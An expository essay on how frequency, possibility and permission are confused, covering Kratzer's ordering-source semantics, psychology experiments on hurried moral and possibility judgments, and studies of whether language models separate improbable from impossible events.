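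Rewording the question usually separates the readings. A statistic can answer "How much does a nurse normally earn?", but an answer to "What would be fair pay for a nurse?" needs reasons. Average pay may be one of them, since nurses will leave a hospital that pays much less than its neighbours, but the average alone does not show that the pay is fair. If the context does not show which question the user meant, an assistant can give the average and say that it is only an average.

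### Can a ranking of worlds measure likelihood?

In Kratzer's theory, an ordering source ranks possible worlds, for example by how normal they are. She also used this ranking to define comparisons of likelihood. Write A for the set of accessible worlds where one claim is true, and B for the set where another is true. The first claim is at least as likely as the second if every world in B has a world in A that ranks at least as high:

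for every b ∈ B there is an a ∈ A such that a ≽ b

The definition uses no numbers. Kratzer thought that knowing a language does not by itself give anyone the precise notion of probability that scientists use, and people called things likely long before there was a theory of probability.

The philosopher Seth Yalcin and Lassiter showed that Kratzer's definition gives wrong results with "or". Suppose a train will arrive at platform 1 with probability 0.4, platform 2 with probability 0.3, or platform 3 with probability 0.3. One world represents each outcome, and the platform 1 world is the most normal, with the other two tied. The definition correctly makes platform 1 likelier than platform 2 and likelier than platform 3. But because the platform 1 world is more normal than both of the others, the definition also makes platform 1 likelier than "platform 2 or 3", which has a probability of 0.6.

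This is the disjunction problem. It does not depend on the details of the example, since on Kratzer's definition the following inference is always valid:

- A is at least as likely as B.
- A is at least as likely as C.
- Therefore, A is at least as likely as "B or C".

The inference fails for a fair coin. Heads is at least as likely as heads and at least as likely as tails, so by this inference heads is at least as likely as "heads or tails", which is certain. The problem also affects *probably*. If "probably" means "more likely than not", the definition implies that the train will probably arrive at platform 1, although the chance is only 40%. With a hundred platforms, the train would "probably" arrive at the most normal one even if the chance were 2%. In 2012, Kratzer suggested a different definition, which sets aside the worlds that the two claims share. According to Holliday and Icard,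 Lassiter found that it still fails when the claims have no worlds in common, as with the platforms.

Yalcin and Lassiter propose to use probabilities instead. A probability measure μ gives each claim a number from 0 to 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of theirs:

μ(A or B) = μ(A) + μ(B)

One claim is at least as likely as another if its probability is at least as high. Platform 1 is then more likely than either of the others alone but less likely than the two together (0.4 against 0.6). Other philosophers give probability a larger role. In *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, Moss (2015) treats the meaning of a sentence as a set of probability measures, whereas the traditional theory treats it as a set of worlds.

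Holliday and Icard replied that a ranking of worlds may be enough after all, if the worlds are matched one to one. Each world in B must be matched with a different world in A that ranks at least as high. The platform 1 world can be matched with the platform 2 world or the platform 3 world, but not both.

| Comparison | Probabilities | Kratzer's original definition | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
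| Platform 1 or platform 2 | 1 is likelier (0.4 to 0.3) | 1 is likelier | 1 is likelier |
| Platform 1 or platform 3 | 1 is likelier (0.4 to 0.3) | 1 is likelier | 1 is likelier |
| Platform 1 or "2 or 3" | "2 or 3" is likelier (0.6 to 0.4) | 1 is likelier | no verdict |

The missing verdict is reasonable because the ranking alone does not contain enough information to decide, as Holliday and Icard point out with a similar example. If the probabilities were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the three worlds would have the same ranking, but platform 1 would be likelier than the other two together. More detailed worlds can supply the missing information. Suppose ten equally normal worlds represent the possibilities, four for platform 1 and three for each of the others. Each of the four can be matched with a different one of the six, but there are too few to match all six in return, so "platform 2 or 3" correctly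 comes out likelier.

This works because there are only finitely many worlds to match. Marushak's *Probability Modals and Infinite Domains* considers someone who knows that the number of stars is finite but has no idea of an upper limit. If all the numbers are equally normal, we can pair each number with its double, so every number gets a different even partner. This matching makes "The number of stars is even" at least as likely as "The number of stars is even or odd". Holliday and Icard avoid such results by excluding rankings that contain an endless series of worlds, each ranked at least as high as the one before. Marushak objects that this prevents anyone from treating infinitely many outcomes as equally likely, which a probability measure allows if each outcome gets a probability of zero. But a probability of zero makes a possible number of stars no likelier than a contradiction, so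 Marushak adds a clause to the probabilistic definition to prevent this.

Ordinary speech may not settle the dispute. Holliday and Icard ask what evidence would show that speakers rely on full probability rather than a weaker kind of comparison, and find that the simplest test needs five possible outcomes. Their example consists of four claims about the winner of the World Cup:

- Argentina or England is likelier to win than China or Denmark.
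- Brazil or China is likelier than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is likelier than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is likelier than Brazil or England.

No probabilities fit all four claims. Each team appears as often on the likelier side as on the less likely side, so the two sides have the same total probability, but the claims require the likelier side's total to be higher. Few people would notice this without doing the sum.

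For everyday questions about trains and nurses, either approach works. Both reject the idea that the most normal outcome must be likelier than all the others together, and neither gives a reason to use probability for questions about rules. Marushak notes that the inference that fails for likelihood is arguably valid for comparisons of what is better according to some norm. If a year of leave is at least as good for a family as six months, and at least as good as three months, it does seem at least as good as "six months or three". The chances of separate outcomes add up, but there is no similar sum for what the rules allow. According to LINGUIST List's *Cognitive Science; Pragmatics; Semantics*, a review of Lassiter's 2017 book, Lassiter too concludes that theories like Kratzer's account for deontic modality but not for epistemic modality.

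### Four mistakes

An answer can confuse what is common with what is possible or permitted in four ways.

A listener may take a modal in the wrong sense. In *An Introduction to the Syntax and Semantics of Modal Auxiliary Constructions*, Wolfsdorf gives the example "Janet may attend the board meeting", which can be a guess or a statement of the rules. If a colleague who wants to know the rules asks whether Janet may attend, "I doubt it, she has missed the last six" doesn't help, even if it is true. The opposite mistake is to tell a caterer who needs to know how many lunches to bring that the rules allow Janet to attend. Even a reference to the law does not always show which sense is right. Wolfsdorf cites the linguist Fabrice Nauze's example of a suspect, Jockl, whose trial has not begun. "In view of what the law provides, Jockl may be executed" is then a guess about the outcome, not a statement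 that someone has permission to execute him.

Someone may understand that a question is about possibility but still infer that a rare thing is impossible. For example, an assistant might say that a person can't survive a fall of 5,000 metres without a parachute, because people who fall that far die. That answer would be false, because in March 1944 Nicholas Alkemade, a British airman, jumped without a parachute from a burning bomber at about 5,500 metres and survived. Trees and snow broke his fall.

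Someone may infer that a common practice is permitted or that a rare one is forbidden. If a waiter in Britain asks whether he may leave cash tips off his tax return, "Yes, everyone does" is bad advice even if everyone does, because cash tips are taxable. Common practice creates some customs, but it does not change tax law. Conversely, few husbands in England take their wife's surname, so an assistant might wrongly tell a man that he may not take his wife's.

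Someone may let their values alter their estimate of how common something is. Suppose a researcher asks what share of waiters declare all their tips, and an assistant replies that most do, because the law requires it. The assistant has inferred what waiters do from what they are supposed to do. Someone who disapproves of tax evaders could also overestimate how many there are.

Different mistakes can produce the same answer. An assistant that answers a question about parental leave law with "No, fathers take only a few months" may have misread it as a question about what fathers usually do. Or it may have understood the question and inferred from the statistics that the law forbids longer leave. Both mistakes mislead the user, but they need different corrections.

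None of this makes it wrong to use frequency as evidence. How much a frequency proves about a rule depends on how much the rule would change it. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | forbidden) / P(evidence | allowed)

Suppose a driver thinks parking on a busy street is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees no parked cars. If 95% of such streets are empty where parking is forbidden, but only 5% where it is allowed, the odds of a ban rise from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. Now suppose a man thinks the law is equally likely to allow or forbid a husband to take his wife's surname, and he has never met a husband who did. Under a ban, he would certainly have met none. But if few husbands want to do it, he might have a 90% chance of meeting none even where it is allowed. The odds of a ban then rise only to about 1.1:1,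 a probability of 53%. These figures are invented, but they show why an empty street is good evidence of a ban, while never having met such a husband is hardly any.

The same reasoning applies to possibility. If thousands of trained runners have tried to run a mile in three minutes and all have failed, that is much stronger evidence that people cannot do it than if hardly anyone had tried.

Values can also be evidence of how people behave, since laws and disapproval deter people. Someone with no figures on speeding may reasonably guess that the law makes it less common. If an official count is available, it should replace that guess, however strongly they disapprove of speeding.

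## Do people keep frequency, possibility and permission apart?

Adults who have time to think mostly distinguish between what is common, what is possible and what is permitted. They do this less well when they have to answer in about a second, and young children do even worse. These findings give a baseline for language models, since a confusion that most people share is not unique to machines. They also suggest which confusions are likely to appear in the text that models learn from.

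### Answers in a second and a half

*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) compared hurried and considered judgments of whether 144 acts were possible. Half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, while the other half could reflect. In one scenario, Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy intersection. The acts were of five kinds, and for Josh they included hailing a taxi (ordinary), fixing the car by banging on it (improbable), teleporting (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transportation (immoral) and selling the car for a ride (irrational).

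Both groups called the ordinary acts possible. According to Phillips (2017), in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, the hurried group called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, and the other group rarely did. A Harvard news article, *Me, steal?* (2017), gives higher figures for immoral acts alone, up to a half for the hurried group and a quarter for the other. Phillips's 40% may be lower because it includes irrational acts, for which the effect was smaller, but "rarely" is hard to reconcile with a quarter. A later experiment supports the quarter. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, by Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), adults told to reflect still called immoral acts impossible more than 25% of the time, as Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) point out in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their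 Judgments of Actuality*.

Phillips reports a similar pattern for words other than "possible". When people judged what Josh *could*, *might* or *may* do, time pressure moved their answers closer to those about what he *ought* to do. Hurried judgments also predicted when people would say that someone was forced to act, which normally implies having no alternative. A woman who keeps a ruinous promise may say that she had no choice, although she could have broken it. People seem to exclude breaking the promise from her alternatives because it would be wrong.

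Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, which means a journal accepted the study's plan before they collected the data. They found the same effect, and its size varied with how immoral the act was (killing a person or torturing a child, for example). They also moved the stories to a war, where the rules permit killing combatants but not civilians. If fast judgments of possibility followed the rules in force, this change should have altered them, but it did not do so in the way Watkins and Brandt expected. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only this replication in its entry *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. Acierno and colleagues found the effect again with 192 new participants and 240 acts, though Phillips was on that team.

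Immoral acts also tend to be unusual, so a hurried participant might call sneaking onto a bus impossible because few people in Josh's position would do it. In ratings that Acierno and colleagues collected beforehand, people considered the immoral acts almost as improbable as the acts designed to be improbable. Watkins and Brandt varied how wrong the acts were, but this doesn't separate immorality from rarity, because torturing a child is presumably rarer than killing an adult as well as worse. A cleaner test would use wrongs that most people commit, such as speeding or small lies.

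People who write legal guides or forum posts usually have more than a second and a half to think, so a model's training text probably contains more considered judgments than hurried ones. That makes considered judgments the fairer baseline for a model. Even in these, people call many immoral acts impossible.

### Rare acts and permission

Acierno and colleagues also tested for an influence in the other direction, of what is possible or likely on what people judge to be permitted. In one of their 12 stories, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class, which includes a child with a nut allergy, and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts. She might serve ice cream instead, lie that the cake is nut-free, discover a nut-free cake in the house, postpone the party for a month or zap the nuts from the cake. The researchers gave 584 people 20 such acts per story. Each participant judged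 all the acts by one of five standards: whether Emily should do it, whether she should be allowed to, whether others would approve, whether it was okay, or whether it was morally acceptable.

Fast answers were more often "no" for improbable acts, and to a lesser degree for irrational and physically impossible ones. Speed made no significant difference to answers about immoral acts. This comes close to the mistake of treating rare things as forbidden, but some of the improbable acts depended on luck. Emily can look for a nut-free cake, but she cannot choose to discover one, just as the small child in the darts example cannot choose to hit the bullseye. "Should she discover a nut-free cake?" is therefore an odd question, and people with only a second to answer might say no just because it is odd.

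People also distinguished less between the five standards when they answered quickly. The researchers calculated how closely people's answers on each pair of standards correlated across acts. For immoral acts, the average correlation was 0.83 when people answered quickly and 0.23 when they answered slowly. So people give much the same answer to whether a lie would be acceptable and whether Emily should tell it, unless they have time to think.

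The results don't fit the idea that hurried people guess or fall back on "no". Guessing would have lowered the correlations, and a general tendency to say "no" would have reduced approval of every kind of act and left the correlations about the same. Hurried participants did call physically impossible acts possible more often, which looks like guesswork. The researchers classified each answer by how long it took, so a quick answer from someone with unlimited time counted as fast, even though that person may have answered quickly because the case was easy. The main results held when the researchers kept to the original groups.

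Fast judgments of possibility correlated with judgments on all five moral standards, at 0.68 to 0.80 when the moral judgments were fast and 0.53 to 0.71 when they were slow. The correlation also appeared within single kinds of act, such as irrational ones, where it was significant in 21 of 25 comparisons for fast moral judgments and 11 of 25 for slow ones. It therefore doesn't come only from people accepting ordinary acts, such as taking a taxi, and rejecting impossible ones, such as teleporting.

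*Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* reports experiments in which people ascribed moral requirements as readily to someone who could not meet them as to someone who could, although they did take inability into account when assigning blame. These judgments conflict with the principle, often held by philosophers, that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Accepting this principle would explain why people connect permission with possibility, but given these results, the connection in fast judgments probably does not come from a principle that people hold on reflection.

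### What children say

Young children confuse the improbable with the impossible much more than adults do. In 2007 Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged 4 to 8 whether a person could do various things in real life. Some were impossible, such as walking through a wall, and others only improbable, such as keeping a lion as a pet or making a building shaped like a coffee mug. According to a summary by Pabla and colleagues, four-year-olds denied that the improbable acts were possible nearly as often as they denied the impossible ones. Six-year-olds denied the improbable acts about half the time, and eight-year-olds still accepted fewer of them than adults did. Later researchers found the same in other countries. Telling children about similar events, or in some cases about what could cause the event, makes them more willing to say it is possible, but many still say it isn't.

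Children do distinguish improbable events from impossible ones, even though these answers don't show it. Goulding and colleagues found in 2024 that children aged 5 to 9 took longer to judge improbable events than to judge impossible or ordinary ones. In other research, four-year-olds making up stories preferred improbable events to impossible ones. A child who says that nobody could keep a lion still treats that somewhat differently from walking through a wall, and yes-or-no questions may fail to reveal similar differences in a language model.

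Young children also often deny that people can break rules. Shtulman and Phillips (2018) studied how children aged 3 to 10 judge what could and should happen. The younger children said that people could not do about half of the forbidden or unconventional things they were asked about, such as lying to a parent or wearing pyjamas to school. They also tended to make the reverse mistake, judging improbable and impossible events to be wrong and to deserve punishment.

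These denials decline with age more in some places than in others. In a 2013 study that Pabla and colleagues cite, researchers asked children aged 4 to 11 in the United States and Nepal whether someone who normally says nice things to friends could choose to say something mean. Older American children said yes, but younger American children and Nepalese children of every age tested often said no.

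Roberts, Gelman and Ho tested whether children infer what members of a group ought to do from what the group does. They told children about two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways, such as which berries they ate. Children disapproved of a Hibble who ate the berries typical of Glerks, although nobody had mentioned a rule, and this disapproval weakened with age. The children's inference may have been sensible, since the habits of an unknown people are some evidence of their customs. But a habit like eating certain berries need not reflect any rule, and older children seem to have recognised this.

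### What counts as normal

Some confusion between frequency and value remains in adults' ordinary vocabulary. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average for each, another gave the ideal, and a third said what amount was normal. For television, people put the average at four hours but the normal amount at about three.

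The "normal" figure lay between the average and the ideal for 70% of the quantities, compared with the third that Bear and Knobe expected by chance. Both estimates helped to predict it, but the average counted for about twice as much (regression coefficients of 0.70 and 0.33, on a logarithmic scale). Including the ideal improved accuracy only slightly, because the average alone accounted for 93% of the variation across quantities that ranged from hours to calories. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ, so the 70% does not apply to every use of the word "normal".

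Bear and Knobe found this influence beyond the word "normal", in judgments of what counts as a large amount and of how typical an example is of its category. In their last study, people who learned about an unfamiliar category combined what they heard about its average with what they heard about its ideal.

This complicates the idea of a stereotypical ordering source, which ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. If normality is partly an ideal, a statement about what normally happens is not purely about frequency. Suppose people in a town believe that fathers take four months of leave on average and think that eight would be ideal. They might call five or six months normal. A language model that learned from their conversations and took "normal" to mean "average" would overestimate how much leave fathers take, even if everyone in the town knew the correct average.

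### From common to right

Adults also infer approval from frequency. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found a strong association between "common" and "moral" in an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a response key. In further experiments, participants inferred injunctive norms (what people approve of) from descriptive norms (what people do), and vice versa, and tended to mix up the two when recalling what they had read. Learning how common a behaviour was also influenced their own moral judgments.

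Two larger sets of experiments had similar results. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies that described behaviours as common or uncommon to a total of 2,671 people. The descriptions changed both what people believed others approved of and what they themselves considered moral. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) found that people's moral judgements of a behaviour depend consistently on how common it seems. Lindström suggested in a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time.

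The association also appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 European countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviours were, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent than others did tended to find it more justified. Each person also tended to be more lenient towards the behaviours they thought were more frequent. The survey cannot show which belief came first. People who cheat on their taxes have a motive both to excuse it and to believe that everyone does it, so their values may be distorting their estimates of frequency.

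Some of these inferences are reasonable, since frequency can be evidence of what people accept. It is less clear why frequency should make an act right, though it is sometimes relevant. If most of a town's residents water their gardens during a drought, one person who refrains saves very little water and may lose plants that the neighbours keep alive, so using the hose may seem less unfair. The experiments show that frequency affects moral judgment, but not how often the effect is unreasonable. They also concern approval and morality rather than law, so they do not show that people who learn that few fathers take a year of leave will conclude that the law forbids it.

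### Three explanations

Treating bad options as impossible may be a useful shortcut. Josh has little time and far more options than he can consider, and hijacking the next car is almost never worth considering. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. They proposed that this bias exists mainly to help people decide what to do. In nine experiments with 3,972 Americans, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) found evidence that people rely on stored values, so the options that come to mind are ones that have generally been good in the past. Cushman also told Harvard that seeing bad options as impossible may keep people from being tempted by them.

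If this is a shortcut, people should drop it when it stops being useful. Ongchoco, Knobe and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People's thinking plans adapt to the problem they're trying to solve*, tested this with puzzles that gave players time to mentally try out six pieces before choosing between some of them. Larger pieces were potentially worth more, and players at first concentrated on those. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that it helped to know which piece to avoid, players thought first about the pieces that could be poor. By contrast, in Watkins and Brandt's study, a war setting failed to shift judgments as expected. The results may differ because the puzzle was new, while people have learned since childhood that killing is wrong. Choosing which piece to think about is also a different task from judging whether an act is possible.

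Another explanation is that the mind does not fully separate possibility from permission. People start with a single representation of what can and may be done, and distinguish the two only with age or reflection. This would explain why young children think that strange events are wrong and that wrong acts are impossible, and why hurried adults give such similar answers to different moral questions. This explanation is compatible with the shortcut, since people might have a single representation because it helps them choose.

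The third explanation is that participants take "could" to mean "is allowed to". "You can't wear pyjamas to school" states a rule, so a child who says that nobody could do it may mean that nobody is allowed to. Pabla and colleagues tested this by asking 159 children aged 4 to 7 about ordinary, improbable and immoral acts. Half of the children heard questions such as "In real life, could someone have a pet peacock?" and the other half heard questions such as "In real life, has someone ever had a pet peacock?", which cannot be about permission. If ambiguity were the cause, the second wording should have produced far more "yes" answers.

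For immoral acts, such as cheating in a game or tripping someone, it made no significant difference whether children were asked if the thing had happened or if it could happen. Children under 5 mostly said no, and those over about 6 years and 4 months mostly said yes. For improbable acts, children were even less likely to say that the thing had happened than that it could happen. In a second experiment, 61 children aged 5 to 7 heard that somebody claimed to have done each thing, and judged whether the claim could be true. They mostly rejected the improbable claims and accepted about half of the immoral ones.

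The result for immoral acts is the more surprising of the two. A child who has never heard of a pet peacock may assume that nobody has had one, but most young children have seen someone cheat at a game. Pabla and colleagues suggest that asking about people in general does not prompt children to search their memories, but that asking "have you ever" might.

The ambiguity of *could* is still a better explanation for some adult answers. Adults with unlimited time still call a quarter of immoral acts impossible, and many of them may well mean that Josh mustn't do such things. Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation for hurried judgments. Questions with *might* produce a similar pattern, even though *might* hardly ever expresses permission in such questions. However, people who answer what Josh might do could also be predicting how he will behave. The ambiguity of *could* also can't explain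 why answering quickly made people less willing to call improbable acts "morally acceptable".

Nobody seems to have asked adults the "has someone ever" question under time pressure. If they still denied that anyone had ever sneaked onto a bus, ambiguity could not be the reason. Giving people a task that gives them reason to consider theft, such as planning a shop's security, would help to separate the other two explanations. If the effect is a flexible shortcut, they should be less inclined to call theft impossible. If possibility and permission share one representation, the task should matter much less, because stealing is as wrong as before. Pabla and colleagues also point out that each child in their experiments answered only one type of question. With a shared representation, a child who says that nobody could break a plate on purpose should also say that nobody ever has and that nobody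 should.

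## Can language models tell the improbable from the impossible?

Language models distinguish improbable events from impossible ones better than the probabilities they assign to sentences suggest. They often assign a higher probability to a sentence about an impossible event than to one about an improbable event, but their internal activations separate the two kinds of event more reliably. Nearly all of this evidence comes from base models, so it bears only indirectly on how a chat assistant would answer.

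### Laptops that buy teachers

In an early test, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) paired ordinary sentences with versions that swap the two participants. In 128 pairs, the swap gives an object a role that normally needs a living being, so most of the swapped events are impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, both participants are living beings, so the swapped event is often just unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

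A model got a pair right if it gave the ordinary sentence a higher probability than the other sentence. For the two models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, the researchers used a similar score. Both sentences in a pair contain the same words, so a model could not get a pair right just by giving rare words low probabilities.

The five models had up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They were right on 93% to 98% of the laptop pairs and 74% to 84% of the nanny pairs. People did better, as their average plausibility ratings favoured the ordinary sentence in every laptop pair and in 95% of the nanny pairs. Their perfect score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had excluded anyone whose ratings of the ordinary and swapped laptop sentences differed by less than one point out of seven. The researchers did not use the nanny pairs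 to exclude anyone, and the models fell furthest behind people on those pairs.

The nanny pairs are harder to begin with, since a boy tutoring a nanny is not very strange. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the two sentences differed by an average of 0.78 for the laptop pairs and 0.38 for the nanny pairs. But people's accuracy was only 5 percentage points lower on the nanny pairs, while the models' was 18 points lower on average. Larger models narrowed this gap but did not close it.

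These results don't establish that models recognise impossibility well and have trouble only with likelihood, because every pair contained an ordinary event. A model that ranked events only by how usual they are, with no separate representation of what is possible, would also do well. It would do better on the laptop pairs too, since a laptop buying a teacher is about as unusual as an event can be. To find out whether a model distinguishes possibility from frequency, researchers have to compare an unusual event with an impossible one.

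### Explorers, brakes and parking tickets

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. The title alludes to Holmes's advice to eliminate the impossible and accept what is left, however improbable. They report testing 35 base models, though their table of English scores lists 40. The models come from families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Each English comparison used 154 pairs of sentences, and each Mandarin one used 57.

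The two sentences in a pair differ by one word. That word determines whether the event is possible and whether it is typical. The word itself may also be related or unrelated in meaning to the rest of the sentence. One set of English sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings:

| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
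| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

In ordinary text, typical events are possible, and people usually describe them in related words. A model that relied entirely on related words would therefore seem to recognise possible events until someone tested it on a possible event described in unrelated words and an impossible one described in related words. "Guest" and "medication" make one such pair. Another pairs the possible event of a car getting a parking ticket from an explorer with the impossible event of it getting one from a brake.

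The next table gives the share of pairs in which the models assigned the possible sentence the higher probability, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Guessing would give 50%. Each word stands for all the sentences of its kind.

| Possible ending | Against "stamp" | Against "medication" |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 96–100% | 86–98% |
| patient | 87–99% | 69–79% |
| guest | 68–85% | 17–43% |

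The models scored lower when the possible event was less typical and its wording less related, and lower still when the impossible word was a related one. In the hardest comparison, every model scored below chance in English. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored lowest, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability in about five-sixths of pairs. As in Kauf and colleagues' results, the models were worse at ranking a typical event above an atypical one than above an impossible one.

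The Mandarin results showed the same pattern. Scores in the hardest comparison were slightly higher than in English, at 22% to 50%, but scores in the other comparisons were lower. When the impossible word was unrelated, for example, the models ranked the possible but atypical event first in only 47% to 69% of pairs. The sentences may partly explain the lower scores. The Mandarin counterpart of the guest who discovers a cure is a student who "hung the math problem", which is possible only if the problem is written on something. Participants in an earlier study had confirmed that the impossible English sentences were less plausible, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no such check for the Mandarin sentences.

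In a further analysis of the English pairs, the relatedness of each word, the typicality of each event and the frequency of each word all affected the models' scores when the others were held constant. The statistical evidence was strongest for word frequency. So a model may rank "guest" below "medication" for several reasons unrelated to whether guests can discover cures.

People also expect related words, even when those words make no sense in the sentence. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants read about visiting an art museum and waiting in a long "line", "painting" or "toothbrush". Neither of the last two makes sense, but the participants' reactions showed that they expected "painting" more than "toothbrush". Language models gave the same result in a later study. Expecting related words is a sensible way to predict text, since writers tend to stay on one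 subject.

It is therefore debatable whether the models are making a mistake when they rank the brake above the explorer. Their task is to predict words, and a text about a car probably mentions brakes more often than explorers. It would be a mistake to treat the ranking as a judgment about events. The results also don't show that models treat rare things as impossible. A model that did so would give the explorer and the brake about the same probability, but these models give the brake a higher one because the word fits the subject.

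In all the impossible sentences in this study, a thing does what only a living being can do. An older test used the physical properties of objects instead. In one story, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water. Clothes are the obvious choice, leaves would work and water would not. According to Michaelov and colleagues, researchers reported in 2022 that two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, did not consistently give possible words like "leaves" a higher probability than impossible ones like "water", but that GPT-3, a larger model from OpenAI, did so on average. The psychologists who wrote the stories made sure that the possible word was no more closely related to the context than the impossible one. Relatedness therefore neither helps nor misleads the models, which makes these items easier than those about brakes.

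### Larger models

Larger models mostly did not outgrow the problem in the hardest English comparison. The smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, scored 41%, and the largest, with 7 billion, scored 38%. Size made hardly any difference in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the smallest model scored 38% and the largest 39%. Both first-generation Gemma models scored at least 40%, while both Gemma 2 models scored below 20%.

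These families differ in training data as well as size, so Michaelov and colleagues also tested Pythia, a set of models released in many sizes, with copies saved at regular points in training. They used ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. On all but the hardest comparison, scores generally rose during training, and the larger models finished highest. On the hardest comparison, training did not raise any model's score above chance.

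Before training, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters scored close to 50% on every comparison, the level expected by chance. By the end, it ranked the doctor above the patient in 81% of pairs and the doctor above the stamp in 99%, but ranked the guest above the medication in only 28%. It had learned which words go together, and this helped in every comparison except the one between the guest and the medication, where those associations were misleading.

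Michaelov and colleagues conclude that more data may make the problem worse. This conclusion is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in their main comparison had 14 billion parameters, and it concerns only the probabilities that models assign to strings.

### Impossible and inconceivable

Whether a brake that writes parking tickets is impossible depends on what "impossible" means. Lepori and colleagues use four modal categories: probable (cooling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). "Cooling a drink with yesterday" doesn't describe anything that could be true or false, even in a world with different laws of nature. A sentence like this violates a requirement of the verb, since people cool drinks with substances or objects, and yesterday is neither.

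Verbs such as "buy" and "discover" require an animate subject, so Lepori and colleagues count the laptop that buys a teacher and the medication that discovers a cure as inconceivable. Under their labels, neither Kauf's sentences nor Michaelov's include any impossible events. This labeling is open to dispute, since a child can follow a story in which a laptop buys a teacher, while nobody can follow one in which somebody cools a drink with yesterday. But it matters for interpreting the results, because a model could be bad at detecting misused verbs and good at detecting violations of physics, or the reverse.

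The four-way division and many of the sentences come from a 2025 study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. One of their impossible sentences is "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and the inconceivable version replaces "a freezer" with "a sigh". People readily tell the two kinds apart even though neither event has any real chance of happening, so their categories contain more than an estimate of likelihood.

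Hu, Sosa and Ullman also measured surprisal, which is higher for less probable strings. The models' average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable sentences. The researchers estimated that the four kinds of sentence are about equally frequent in ordinary text, so this order probably did not come from how often each sentence appeared in the models' training data.

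This seems to contradict Michaelov and colleagues, who found models ranking sentences in the wrong order most of the time. But averages can be in the right order when most individual pairs are not. Suppose a model gives three pairs of sentences these invented surprisals, in bits:

| | Improbable event | Impossible event | Right order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 31 | 30 | no |
| Pair 2 | 33 | 32 | no |
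| Pair 3 | 20 | 37 | yes |
| Average | 28 | 33 | yes |

The model is wrong about two pairs out of three, each time by one bit. It is right about the third by 17 bits, which is enough to put the averages in the right order. The two studies also chose their sentences differently. Michaelov and colleagues looked for pairs in which related words would mislead a model. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not, so their averages cover mostly easier cases.

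Averages in the right order are little help in judging a single event. In the example, one improbable event has a surprisal of 31 bits and one impossible event has 30, so no cut-off would sort all six sentences correctly. The problem is worse in real text because longer sentences usually have higher surprisal, whatever they describe.

### Looking inside the model

To output a string's probability, a model passes the text through a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its activations. This list has thousands of entries in the larger models that Lepori and colleagues tested. The activations may contain information that has little effect on the model's prediction of the next word. Kauf and colleagues had already found signs that activations reflect how plausible a sentence is, and Lepori's team looked in them for separate categories, such as improbable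 and impossible.

Their method starts with pairs of sentences from the Hu dataset that differ in category, such as one about cooling a drink with snow and one about cooling it with fire. They run each sentence through the model separately and record the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They then subtract one list from the other. Any single difference reflects the particular words as well as the category, since snow differs from fire in many ways. Averaging over many pairs should cancel most of what is particular to each pair and leave what they have in common. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations for the two sentences in a pair, and there are n pairs, the result is

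v = (1/n) × Σ (r⁺ − r⁻)

Lepori and colleagues call v a modal difference vector. It can be thought of as a direction in activation space from one category towards the other. To classify a new pair, they multiply each sentence's activations by v, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total should belong to the first category.

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and the snow sentence gave (4, 1) and the fire sentence (1, 2). The difference is (3, −1). If a second pair gives a difference of (1, −1), the average is v = (2, −1). Now suppose a new sentence about cleaning a road has activations (3, 2), and one about cleaning a cloud has activations (1, 3). The total for the road sentence is 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4, and the total for the cloud sentence is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. The road sentence has the higher total, so the method correctly labels it improbable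 and the cloud sentence impossible.

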